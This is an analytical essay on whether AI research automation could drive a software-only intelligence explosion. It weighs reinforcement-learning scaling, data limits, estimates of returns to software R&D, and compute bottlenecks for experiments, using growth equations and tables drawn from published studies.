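Larger models also learn more from the same amount of reinforcement learning. A model that uses 17 billion of its parameters at a time passed the final score of an 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement learning compute. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found the same pattern in mathematical reasoning for models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, but the benefit of size levelled off among the largest models. The 32-billion model was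 ahead of the 72-billion one at first, because a smaller model gets more training steps from the same compute. The growth of pre-training therefore probably contributed to past gains from post-training, though how much is unclear.

A one-time increase in compute also accounts for a good deal of these gains. DeepSeek used about 3.75 per cent as much compute for the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, as for its pre-training. Developers starting from such a low base could increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold at little cost, as OpenAI did between o1 and o3. A 27-fold increase would bring it level with pre-training, and further increases would then add substantially to the cost of the whole model.

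Toby Ord of Oxford University argues that the returns are poor as well. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he estimates from OpenAI's published benchmark results that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. In a forum version, *How well does RL scale*, he extends this to the steps between early GPT models, each of which used about 100 times the pre-training compute of the last. He takes such a step to be worth about 1,000 times more inference compute. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, a GPT-sized step would take a million times more reinforcement learning compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that this rests on limited data and that the cost of reaching any given capability falls fast. The reply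 is fair, because Ord's estimate describes what more compute does with the method held fixed, while a software-only explosion would supply better methods and environments.

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents at Google DeepMind to play two games. Their scaling laws could predict performance in runs up to 100 times larger than those used to fit the laws. But in one game the best model size did not grow steadily with compute, and they argue that no scaling law will hold for every environment. Their agents were not language models, so the result bears only indirectly on the maths experiments.

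### Can automated researchers make their own data?

If better data produced most past software gains, future software-only progress depends on whether AI systems can keep producing better data. The stock of good human text is limited. One researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM counts about 1 trillion tokens of research papers and 1.8 trillion of books, and DeepMind had already trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022. Patel and Han, whose corpora were mostly selections from the same web crawl, point out that developers can improve a fixed set of data only so much.

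Greenblatt replies that most of this work is ordinary research. In the debate with Patel, he described the step from OpenWebText to FineWeb, a later filtered corpus, as an algorithmic improvement that researchers can study with some chips and no expert-written data. After the results came out, he observed that many improvements in text corpora look like things automated researchers could test by changing a filter, training a small model on the filtered text and keeping the filter if the score rises. Patel and Han's largest runs would each take less than a day on a single H100 chip, so an AI company could run thousands at once. The experiment therefore supports his point about web text, although a filter chosen in small runs may harm large ones.

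Patel worries mainly about data from human experts, which developers buy as demonstrations and environments. He cited a report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize, a company that builds environments. Greenblatt answered that AI companies spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on compute as on data. Patel countered that oil is only about 1.5 per cent of world output and the economy would still stop without it. He is right that an input can be essential even if it accounts for a small share of spending. But Greenblatt also claims that environments have improved mainly because developers know better what to build and use AI systems to build them. He estimates that if each company's spending on individual human-made examples had stayed at about $100 million a year, AI progress would be less than 25 per cent slower. This is an outsider's informed guess, and no published experiment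 has tested it.

People who build environments see more obstacles. Peter McIntyre, who heads Trajectory Labs, which makes environments for several leading AI companies, told Transformer that human expertise is a severe limit. His company needs specialists in attacking AI systems to build tasks that teach models to resist such attacks, and there are few to hire. He has a commercial reason to stress the value of experts, but he also has direct experience of companies scaling up too fast, and he says that when they do, "you'll just produce slop."

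Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes shortages of data quantity (more data like what developers have), quality (better demonstrations of the same skills) and coverage (data on skills the model has never seen). It accepts that shortages could significantly delay AI systems in matching human researchers, since there is plenty of code to learn from but little record of good research judgement. It argues that a shortage of quantity is unimportant once AI systems do the research, because software progress reduces the need for data as well as compute, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

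Data quality and coverage would still slow the explosion. So far developers have improved data by filtering it or paying experts, which brings it closer to the best human work. To go beyond that level, AI systems would have to spend compute producing better examples than any that exist. Coverage becomes a problem when AI systems invent new methods. Today's models understand the transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs, but a new architecture would come with perhaps a few AI-written papers. AI systems might therefore be worse at using their own inventions than ours until they wrote a similar amount of material or became able to learn from less.

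Forethought argues that neither problem would stop progress from accelerating, because they would slow every stage by about the same proportion. If successive steps of progress would otherwise take 10, 8 and 6.4 months, a 50 per cent delay would stretch them to 15, 12 and 9.6 months, and each would still be shorter than the last. Forethought thinks data problems are unlikely to more than double the length of the explosion.

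The argument depends on the handicap staying constant. If it grew by 30 per cent with each step, every step would take 1.04 times as long as the one before (0.8 × 1.3), and progress would slow. Data might well become harder to produce the further it has to exceed human work, for example because checking it takes longer. Forethought's best evidence against a large effect is that data in many fields has already approached the level of top experts and software progress may not have slowed there. There is much less evidence from above the human level. Board games and mathematics are encouraging, but both have unusually clear tests of success.

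Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Transformer that AI research consists of many skills that take experience to learn, such as running a huge computing cluster or coordinating dozens of projects. He said much of the necessary data doesn't exist because people haven't written down what they know. Better learning methods cannot extract data that nobody has recorded. Ho is undecided on whether better environments alone could drive an intelligence explosion.

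The two sides differ most about work outside AI research. Forethought expects that AI systems produced by an intelligence explosion could learn a job from as little data as a person needs. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and surroundings for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience, and Forethought guesses that AI could learn most work in competitive industries within a year. Reed considers a chip manufacturer whose entire staff wear cameras and explain what they are doing. He expects that the company would first need months of recordings, that the first attempt would fail, and that researchers would then need more time to learn how to use such data. He thinks such delays would stretch the takeoff by several years.

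## When would software progress alone feed on itself?

A software-only intelligence explosion requires the AI workforce to grow faster than the work needed to find each new improvement. In the equation economists use, whether this happens depends on one number, the returns to software R&D, usually written r. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Published central estimates of r range from about 0.8 to 1.9.

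### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones proposed a version of the equation in 1995 for technology in general. Karthik Tadepalli of the Centre for the Governance of AI applies it to AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Let A be the level of software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a chip, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then:

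growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes how much faster progress goes when more researchers work on it. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. In most models, λ is 1 or less, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of software halves the pace that a given number of researchers can sustain.

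While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire. Suppose that AI systems do all of it on a fixed stock of chips. Software that needs half as much compute to run then doubles the number of AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as software improves, while a smaller λ means growth slows down. Growth therefore speeds up when the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1. When λ is 1, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research effort spent so far.

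Each doubling of software takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, that factor is 0.71, and with β at 1.5 it is 1.41. If the first doubling takes six months, the next four take:

| β (with λ = 1) | r | Months for doublings 1 to 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 6.0, 4.2, 3.0, 2.1, 1.5 | 16.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0 | 30.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 6.0, 8.5, 12.0, 17.0, 24.0 | 67.5 |

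In the top row, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 20.5 months. No real system could do that, so the equation must fail before then. In the bottom row, software keeps improving, but the tenth doubling alone would take more than 11 years.

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it does so depends on the sizes of λ and β. If λ were 0.3 and β were 0.15, r would still be 2, but each doubling would take 0.9 times as long as the last. With the same initial doubling time of six months, the runaway point would be about five years away instead of 20 months.

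### Estimating r from the past

AI systems have never done all of AI research, so researchers estimate r from the years when people did it. If software improved at a steady rate over that time, the growth in effort must have just offset the growing difficulty. In logarithms, λ times the growth of effort equals β times the growth of software, so:

r = log growth of software / log growth of research effort

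If research effort and software both improve 3-fold a year, r is 1. If software improves 10-fold instead, r is ln(10)/ln(3), or about 2.1.

Most estimates measure effort by the number of research staff. Tadepalli uses a growth rate of about 2.4 times a year, based on OpenAI's staff numbers and on headcount at AI companies since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. If recent hires are less productive than early ones, effort has grown more slowly than headcount and r is higher than estimated. Headcount leaves out experiment compute, which has grown faster than staff, so including it would lower r.

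The formula also assumes that both growth rates have been steady for a long time. If hiring sped up only recently, software growth will not yet have caught up, and the ratio will understate r. Many estimates divide a software trend from one period by a staffing trend from another, and Tadepalli concedes that his own does this.

Epoch AI's researchers supplied much of the evidence. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r for computer chess in 2024, and Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated it for several branches of AI research in 2025. Eth and Davidson compared the pace of software progress in many fields with the growth in the number of researchers. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden used their judgement to adjust such estimates. They lowered them because experiments need chips, and raised them because AI researchers would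 get smarter as well as more numerous.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

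Every range extends above 1, and all except Ho and Whitfill's for language models also extend down to 1 or below. The six rows overlap in data and method, so they aren't independent evidence that r is near 1.

In Eth and Davidson's evidence, the pace of software progress varies widely by field. The compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard halved about every 16 months. For game-playing systems, it halved every 4 months in Go and every 25 days in the video game Dota, although over short periods. Among algorithms outside AI that handle very large datasets, nearly half of the types had seen almost no improvement in decades. For language models, Eth and Davidson started from Ho and colleagues' estimate that training efficiency doubles about every 8 months, which omits post-training. They also considered the number of words a dollar buys, which doubles every 3.6 months but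 partly because of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. They chose a doubling time between the two, 6 months, which is a 4-fold gain a year. With staff growing 2.4-fold a year, that gives an r of about 1.6.

Evidence from language models deserves the most weight, because they are the most likely basis for automated researchers. But researchers have worked on them intensely for only a few years, so past progress may have come from easy discoveries that will soon run out. A past ratio is a poor guide to future progress if β rises as a field matures.

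### How the split between compute and software changes r

Compute's share of past progress doesn't appear in the formula. If companies had bought chips faster and software had improved at the same rate, compute's share would be higher and r would be the same. The share still helps in estimating r, because for a given growth in compute, a smaller share means faster software progress. With training compute growing 5-fold a year and staff 2.4-fold, r is above 1 whenever compute's share of progress is below about 65 per cent. Ho and colleagues' estimates for language models put the share at 59 per cent or less, so at face value they support an explosion. Whitfill's correction for selection bias would cut software progress to 1.13-fold a year and r to 0.14.

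Accounting for scale-dependent gains changes r more than the choice between these estimates does. The formula treats all past software growth as the result of research, but the numerator should exclude gains that existing methods yielded only because training runs grew. In the earlier illustration, with effort growing 3-fold and software 10-fold a year, r falls from 2.1 to about 1.05 if half of the logarithmic software gain needed larger runs.

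The table applies the same correction to the range of software estimates, with staff growing 2.4-fold a year.

| Software gain per year | Compute's share if compute grows 5× | r if research produced all of the gain | r if half of the gain needed larger runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 70% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 3× | 59% | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 6× | 47% | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 10× | 41% | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 50× | 29% | 4.5 | 2.3 |

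Halving the rate of software progress is a reasonable first guess, since Forethought calculated that software would have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7 at a fixed run size of 10^18 FLOP. With staff growing 2.4-fold a year, that gives an r of 0.74. A much harsher correction would count only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be constant at every size, a factor of 2.6 over 11 years, which gives an r of about 0.1. This is too harsh because it leaves out better data and the benefit that the transformer already gave in small models.

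In his survey for Epoch AI, Anson Ho corrects the published estimates in both directions. He thinks earlier analyses used too low a rate of software progress, 3-fold a year, and that 10-fold is closer to the truth. He expects this to raise r several-fold, but the formula above gives an increase of about 2.1-fold if the estimate of effort stays the same. He doesn't know how fast software improved before the recent growth of post-training, so the higher rate may not apply to the whole period.

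Ho's downward correction is for the scale of training runs. In existing models, software progress comes either from research effort alone or from research effort combined with experiment compute. As far as he knows, none of them includes larger training runs as a source of software progress, so they may greatly overstate what research achieves. Ho calls the net effect unclear, but he came away thinking an explosion less likely than before. He still sees about a 15 per cent chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year. The downward correction would be smaller if much of the progress came from better data that AI systems could produce without larger runs.

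### Cheaper researchers and more capable ones

Using a single r assumes that all research work is interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that the standard equation therefore implies, oddly, that enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. By the same reasoning, enough copies of a weak AI system would equal a strong one.

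Tadepalli replaces the single workforce with a long list of research tasks. AI systems can do a share α of them, and only people can do the rest. The tasks are complements, so plenty of one kind of work cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one kind can replace another, and when it is below 1, the scarce input limits total output. He uses 0.61. Software can improve in two ways, by letting a chip do more of the work that AI already does (efficiency) or by adding tasks to AI's share (capability).

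He shows that an explosion needs both rising efficiency and a growing AI share of tasks. If efficiency rises but AI's share barely grows, AI work becomes almost free, but human researchers still have to do the remaining tasks. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output could not exceed (1/(1 − α))^(1/(1 − σ)) times what the human staff could produce alone. With α at 50 per cent that limit is about 6 times, and at 90 per cent about 370 times. These are large gains, but the limit has to keep rising for progress to keep accelerating.

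If AI's share of tasks rises but efficiency does not, the company must spread the same chips over more kinds of work, so the AI workforce stays the same size. As ideas get harder to find, a fixed workforce makes slower and slower progress. Efficiency gains enlarge the AI workforce, much as population growth adds human researchers.

Each condition has its own version of r, which has to exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth in work per chip by the growth in research staff. The relevant efficiency is that of running a finished model, because this determines how many AI researchers a company can have. Most earlier estimates used training efficiency as a stand-in. His main source estimates that the compute open models need to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, falls by a factor of 3.2 a year (90 per cent interval 1.5 to 6.8). This estimate is based on prices,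 after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Pooling it with three estimates of training efficiency, including the constant gains from Gundlach and colleagues, he gets an improvement of 2.5 times a year. Since staff grew 2.4 times a year, r for efficiency is 1.07.

Tadepalli measures capability by time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli counts only the 46 per cent of this growth that he attributes to software, because larger training runs would not be available in a software-only explosion. He then uses the spread of task lengths in METR's test set to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. This gives an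 r of 3.45 for capability.

The split between compute and software therefore enters his calculation directly, but it matters little for capability. With his other inputs unchanged, software's share of horizon growth would have to fall from 46 to about 13 per cent before the condition failed. The margin for efficiency is much narrower. In his model, software would feed an explosion if its running efficiency improved 2.5-fold each year, but not if it improved 2.3-fold.

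Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of inputs from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them, only the capability condition in 37 per cent, only the efficiency condition in 7 per cent and neither in 7 per cent. The rate of efficiency progress mattered more than all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. He warns against reading 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence and the data are too noisy for a precise probability.

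His model has gaps in both directions. It omits experiment compute, and it counts an AI system with better research judgement than any person only as an efficiency gain, which leaves out the kind of explosion that AI 2027 describes. The capability result also depends on METR's tasks resembling real research. At OpenAI, models working without help reached an 80 per cent success rate only on research tasks that would take a person up to about 15 minutes. Ramez Naam, a novelist and technology forecaster, notes that the figure for July 2026 was about the same as for the first seven months of the year together. If horizons on real research grow far more slowly than on the benchmark, the margin in the capability condition could disappear. The OpenAI figures are weak evidence of such slow growth, since staff may give models harder tasks as the models improve.

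### How strong is the loop today?

The condition r > 1 applies once AI systems do all of the research. Until then, a doubling of software raises total research effort by less than a factor of 2, because people still do part of the work. If each doubling raises effort by a factor of 2^φ, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(φλ − β), and progress accelerates only if φ × r is above 1. φ would have to exceed 0.53 with Ho and Whitfill's r of 1.89 for language models, and 0.79 with their r of 1.26 for computer vision.

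*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI progress as a network of quantities that affect one another. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. Whether progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each feedback loop, so one weak link can hold back an otherwise strong loop. The paper's rough calculation suggests that the loops are currently too weak to sustain an acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

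They also distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones. AI systems might become very good at improving scores on AI research benchmarks without getting better at other valuable work. The loop could then speed up while producing little that matters outside the company.

Two of the nine economists behind the paper, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call its estimates "very loose" in a METR (2026) research note. They are least certain about how much an increase in capability speeds up algorithmic progress, which is the link that matters most here. They list several reasons an acceleration might end early, including shortages of data, training compute and experiments, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

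Naam is more pessimistic. He estimated in September 2026 that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its present strength at 0.1 to 0.2 if the threshold is 1. He calls the calibration tentative and expects to revise it as data improve.

Naam cites figures showing that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. As a rough measure of φ, this gives ln(1.6)/ln(124), or about 0.1. Multiplying by an r between 1.26 and 1.89 gives a loop strength of 0.12 to 0.18, which is within Naam's range. But counting experiments ignores any improvement in their quality, and a shortage of chips to run them on could explain much of the low figure.

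Naam's estimate is therefore compatible with an r above 1. The loop can be far too weak today, while people still direct the work and check the results, and become strong enough once AI systems take over those tasks. The disagreement is about how far φ will rise and whether r will be the same for AI researchers as it was for human ones.

Naam doubts that it will be. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he argues that adding more AI agents helps much less on hard problems than forecasters assume. In Eth and Davidson's illustration, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. By Naam's account, Chan and colleagues go further and assume that doubling research labour speeds up software progress about 2.6-fold, which implies a λ of about 1.4. Tadepalli's model allows a λ of at most 1. Naam finds that in experiments where larger teams of AI agents work on harder problems,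 the gains grow at best with the logarithm of the team's size and may level off. Under logarithmic returns, going from 1,000 agents to a million helps only about as much as going from one to 1,000, and progress could not keep accelerating.

We can estimate only the ratio λ/β from past data, which strengthens his point. Suppose human researchers had a λ of 0.5 and β was 0.25, giving an r of 2. If β stayed the same but AI agents had a λ of only 0.1, because copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas, r would be 0.4. Nobody has measured λ for automated researchers working on AI, so this could be a serious flaw in every estimate in the table.

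But the experiments Naam relies on measured how well a group solves single hard problems. A research department has thousands of separate questions, and he accepts that more agents help when there are many problems. Better software would also make each agent more capable, a gain that depends little on the number of agents. He also concedes that there is less experimental data than he would like. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, but nobody has published how far a smaller team would have got.

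The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also think an explosion is unlikely. According to the blog Noahpinion, they found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress takes more research spending than the last. They also estimated an economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Neither finding settles the question, because ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero, as it is in all of these models, including those that produce an explosion. If r were 2, for example, a 10-fold yearly gain in software would require research effort to grow 3.2-fold a year, so each doubling would take steadily more effort. An explosion is ruled out only if the effort needed rises faster than software makes AI researchers cheaper to run.

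### Speed, size and ceilings

Even with a favourable r, software cannot improve forever, because any given capability must require some minimum amount of compute. Davidson and Houlden guess that an AI system able to replace every researcher at an AI company might take 10^28 FLOP to train. They estimate that training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning, and they add further gains from better data and better learning methods than the brain's, for a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. They call this range partly guesswork and say that massive uncertainty remains.

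In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, r falls by a fixed amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling. Progress stops accelerating long before the ceiling, when r drops below 1. If r starts at 1.2, that happens a sixth of the way there, after 1 to 2.7 orders of magnitude. If r starts at 2, that happens halfway, after 3 to 8 orders of magnitude. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, two sceptics whom the paper cites, doubt that an explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden's median r and lowest ceiling also give one order of magnitude for the accelerating phase, although progress would stay fast for some time after its peak.

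The simulation starts when AI systems take over all the research. Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as it was from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8, and r then determines whether it accelerates further. Davidson and Houlden found:

| AI progress at recent rates | Chance of reaching it within 1 year | Within 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
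| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

These are years of total AI progress, from compute and software together, and Davidson and Houlden assume that each supplied half. With compute fixed, all progress must come from software, so three years of total progress requires six years' worth of software progress. The assumed split therefore affects the answer even if r stays the same. Three years of total progress would require five years' worth of software progress if software had supplied 60 per cent of past progress, and ten if it had supplied 30 per cent.

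Their headline result depends less on r than on the initial speed-up. At the median, software progress is 8 times as fast from the first day, which gives 4 years of total progress in one year even without further acceleration. If r were below 1, this speed-up would shrink slowly. For example, if software doubled every 6 months before automation, λ is 1 and r is 0.8, the first doubling after an 8-fold speed-up takes about three weeks, and each later one takes 1.19 times as long as the one before. Ten doublings, which would have taken five years, take about 18 months. For the 10-year outcome, Davidson and Houlden say that r must stay favourable until software is close to its ceiling, and that the ceiling must be more than 10 orders of magnitude away.

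Chan and colleagues draw a more dramatic conclusion from Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r, which Chan's paper gives as 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. They don't let r fall as software approaches a ceiling, and they say that the estimates rest on limited data and simplified assumptions.

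Software progress is also limited by how long one AI system takes to help build a better one. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this the generation time and shows that software can reach a vertical asymptote only if it shrinks rapidly towards zero. The standard equation leaves out this requirement because it treats improvement as continuous. In the case with an r of 2, the tenth doubling would take about eight days, while the longest training runs now take three months or more.

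Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote, so software stays finite at every date. Software would grow this way if every round took a month and each brought a larger percentage gain than the last. That could still transform AI within a few years. Companies can shorten the rounds by improving one model repeatedly through post-training, or by using some of the efficiency gains to make training runs shorter. Davidson and Houlden simulated the second approach, with new models trained from scratch each time, and still reached their main conclusion that AI progress, averaged over a year, could easily be more than 3 times as fast as now and might be more than 10 times as fast.

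## Would a fixed supply of chips for experiments stop the loop?

The threshold of r = 1 counts only the work of researchers. AI research also needs chips. Nobody can work out by reasoning alone whether a change to a large neural network will improve it, so researchers have to train models with and without the change and compare them. A company with a million AI researchers and no more chips than before would produce ideas far faster than it could test them. How much this would slow a software-only explosion depends on how far extra thinking can replace experiments.

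Researchers usually test an idea in small models first, and test it in larger ones only if it works. Some tricks, such as a learning-rate adjustment that suits one model size, work at only one scale, according to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, an essay by a member of Gundlach's team. Companies therefore do large trial runs, called derisking runs, before a final training run.

Final runs take a minority of research spending on compute, but it is less clear how much of the rest pays for testing ideas. The estimate of 10 per cent for OpenAI comes from documents the company showed investors in 2024. They listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the $1 billion was only one year's share of a research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts the full research cost at $2 billion, and added this to the training figure because outsiders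 don't know how OpenAI separates training from research.

Companies that follow the leaders should need fewer experiments, since they can copy what already works. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern and found it at MiniMax but not at Z.ai. The evidence is inconclusive, because MiniMax's share of spending on final runs falls to about Z.ai's level when its video models are excluded.

AI systems doing research also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. They found no data on how large that share is at any company.

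### The cap on research speed

Economists describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity production function. For AI research it can be written as:

R = [w × K^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is research effort, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, from people or AI systems. We can set K and L to 1 when AI takes over the research. The weight w measures how much compute matters at that point. If the company divides its budget sensibly, w equals compute's share of research spending.

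The parameter ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which Tadepalli's model applied to research tasks. If ρ is above 0, σ is above 1, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. If ρ is below 0, σ is below 1, and the scarce input limits total output. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, σ approaches 0, and adding researchers without adding chips achieves nothing.

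Suppose that the weights are equal, ρ is −0.2 and the company has no new chips, so K stays at 1. The first term in the brackets is then 0.5. The second is 0.5 × L^(−0.2), which shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With unlimited labour, only the 0.5 remains:

R = 0.5^(1/−0.2) = 0.5^(−5) = 32

Research could therefore go at most 32 times as fast, however many AI researchers the company had. The table shows the speed-up for other amounts of labour and other values of ρ, with equal weights throughout.

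| Research labour | ρ = 0 (σ = 1) | ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | ρ = −0.5 (σ = 0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 3.2× | 2.8× | 2.3× |
| 1,000× | 32× | 10× | 3.8× |
| 1,000,000× | 1,000× | 24× | 4.0× |
| Unlimited | no limit | 32× | 4× |

The cap of 32 at ρ = −0.2 depends heavily on the weights. It falls to 7.6 if compute accounts for two-thirds of research spending and rises to 243 if compute accounts for one-third. Duplicated work would also reduce the speedup. If λ, the exponent on research effort in the growth equation, were 0.5, a 32-fold rise in effort would speed up software progress only 5.7-fold.

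Acceleration would end long before research reached the 32-fold cap on its speed. Progress speeds up only if r, multiplied by the percentage that research effort gains from 1 per cent more labour, is above 1. With equal weights and ρ at −0.2, that percentage is 0.5 at the start, 0.39 after a 10-fold rise in labour and 0.28 after a 100-fold rise, so r must be above 2, 2.6 and 3.5 respectively for progress to keep accelerating. After the 100-fold rise, research would be six times as fast as at the start, which is still a large change, but for most published values of r each further doubling would take longer than the last.

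### When the labour share cuts r

At ρ = 0 the function becomes R = K^w × L^(1−w), known as Cobb-Douglas. There is no cap, but each doubling of labour raises effort by less than a doubling, and by the same proportion every time. With K fixed, the condition for an explosion becomes:

(1 − w) × r > 1

So r is multiplied by labour's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Cottier and colleagues that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. With that share, Ho and Whitfill's r falls from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision.

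Counting experiment compute as part of past research effort also lowers r. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) cites a value calculated this way of about 0.95 for OpenAI. Multiplying that by a one-third labour share gives about 0.32. Davidson and Houlden's central r of 1.2 already includes a deduction for experiments, so reducing it again would count them twice.

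The labour share is hard to estimate. OpenAI reportedly spent about $700 million on salaries in 2024. That is 12 per cent of combined spending on salaries and compute if we count the $5 billion for all research and development compute, and 41 per cent if we count only the $1 billion that it booked as research compute. An explosion would need an r above 8 in the first case and above 2.4 in the second.

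### Opposite answers from the same data

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the only direct estimate of σ for AI companies. It uses data on OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in total. It assumes that each company chose the cheapest mix of researchers and research compute for the amount of research it wanted. Under that assumption, a company uses more compute per researcher when researchers become more expensive relative to compute, and σ measures how much more. If σ were 2, a 10 per cent rise in researchers' pay relative to the price of compute would lead to about 20 per cent more compute per researcher.

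They estimated this in two ways. The baseline counts research compute in raw operations and gives a σ of 2.58, so labour and compute are strong substitutes. The alternative starts from the idea that experiments must grow with the frontier, because a test that was informative for GPT-2 says little about a model thousands of times larger. It replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

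E = x × (research compute / training compute)

The factor x allows for extrapolation from smaller runs. If researchers can learn as much from a run at a thousandth of frontier size as from a full one, x is 1,000. This version gives a σ of −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

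The estimates differ because they price compute in different ways. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, but frontier training runs grew so fast that a single near-frontier experiment became much more expensive. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If compute was getting cheaper, the growing share implies that companies were substituting it for other inputs, but if it was getting more expensive, the growing share implies that they could not easily do without it.

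Whitfill and Wu derived the condition for an explosion in each case. If σ is above 1, the usual condition, r > 1, applies. If σ is exactly 1, r must still exceed 1 after being reduced by the labour share. If σ is below 1, runaway growth requires new ideas to get easier to find as software improves. They consider that implausible, since a fixed team of people could then set off an explosion without any AI researchers.

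They also reran the estimates with different samples and methods:

| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All company-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Google DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the raw-compute estimate is 0.89. Because this is below 1, labour and compute are, on that reading, weak complements even in the version that favours an explosion. With equal weights on the two, research speed would be capped at a little over 300 times its baseline.

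The data cannot show which version is right, mainly because nobody outside the companies knows how much compute went to research each year. Whitfill and Wu assumed research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, so one of the two inputs in the alternative version never changes. The estimate of σ then comes from how staff numbers moved with prices at a given level of training compute. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

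Whitfill and Wu's ratio of research compute to final training runs, one third, also looks too low. Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute as on final training runs in 2024. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect the estimates, because they depend on changes over time, but both would be off if the ratio changed as companies grew.

The other inputs are rough too. Staff numbers include people who do no research, many salaries come from job advertisements and websites, and the chips each company used are partly guesses. Pay, prices and training compute also changed steadily over the decade, so their effects are hard to separate in such a small sample.

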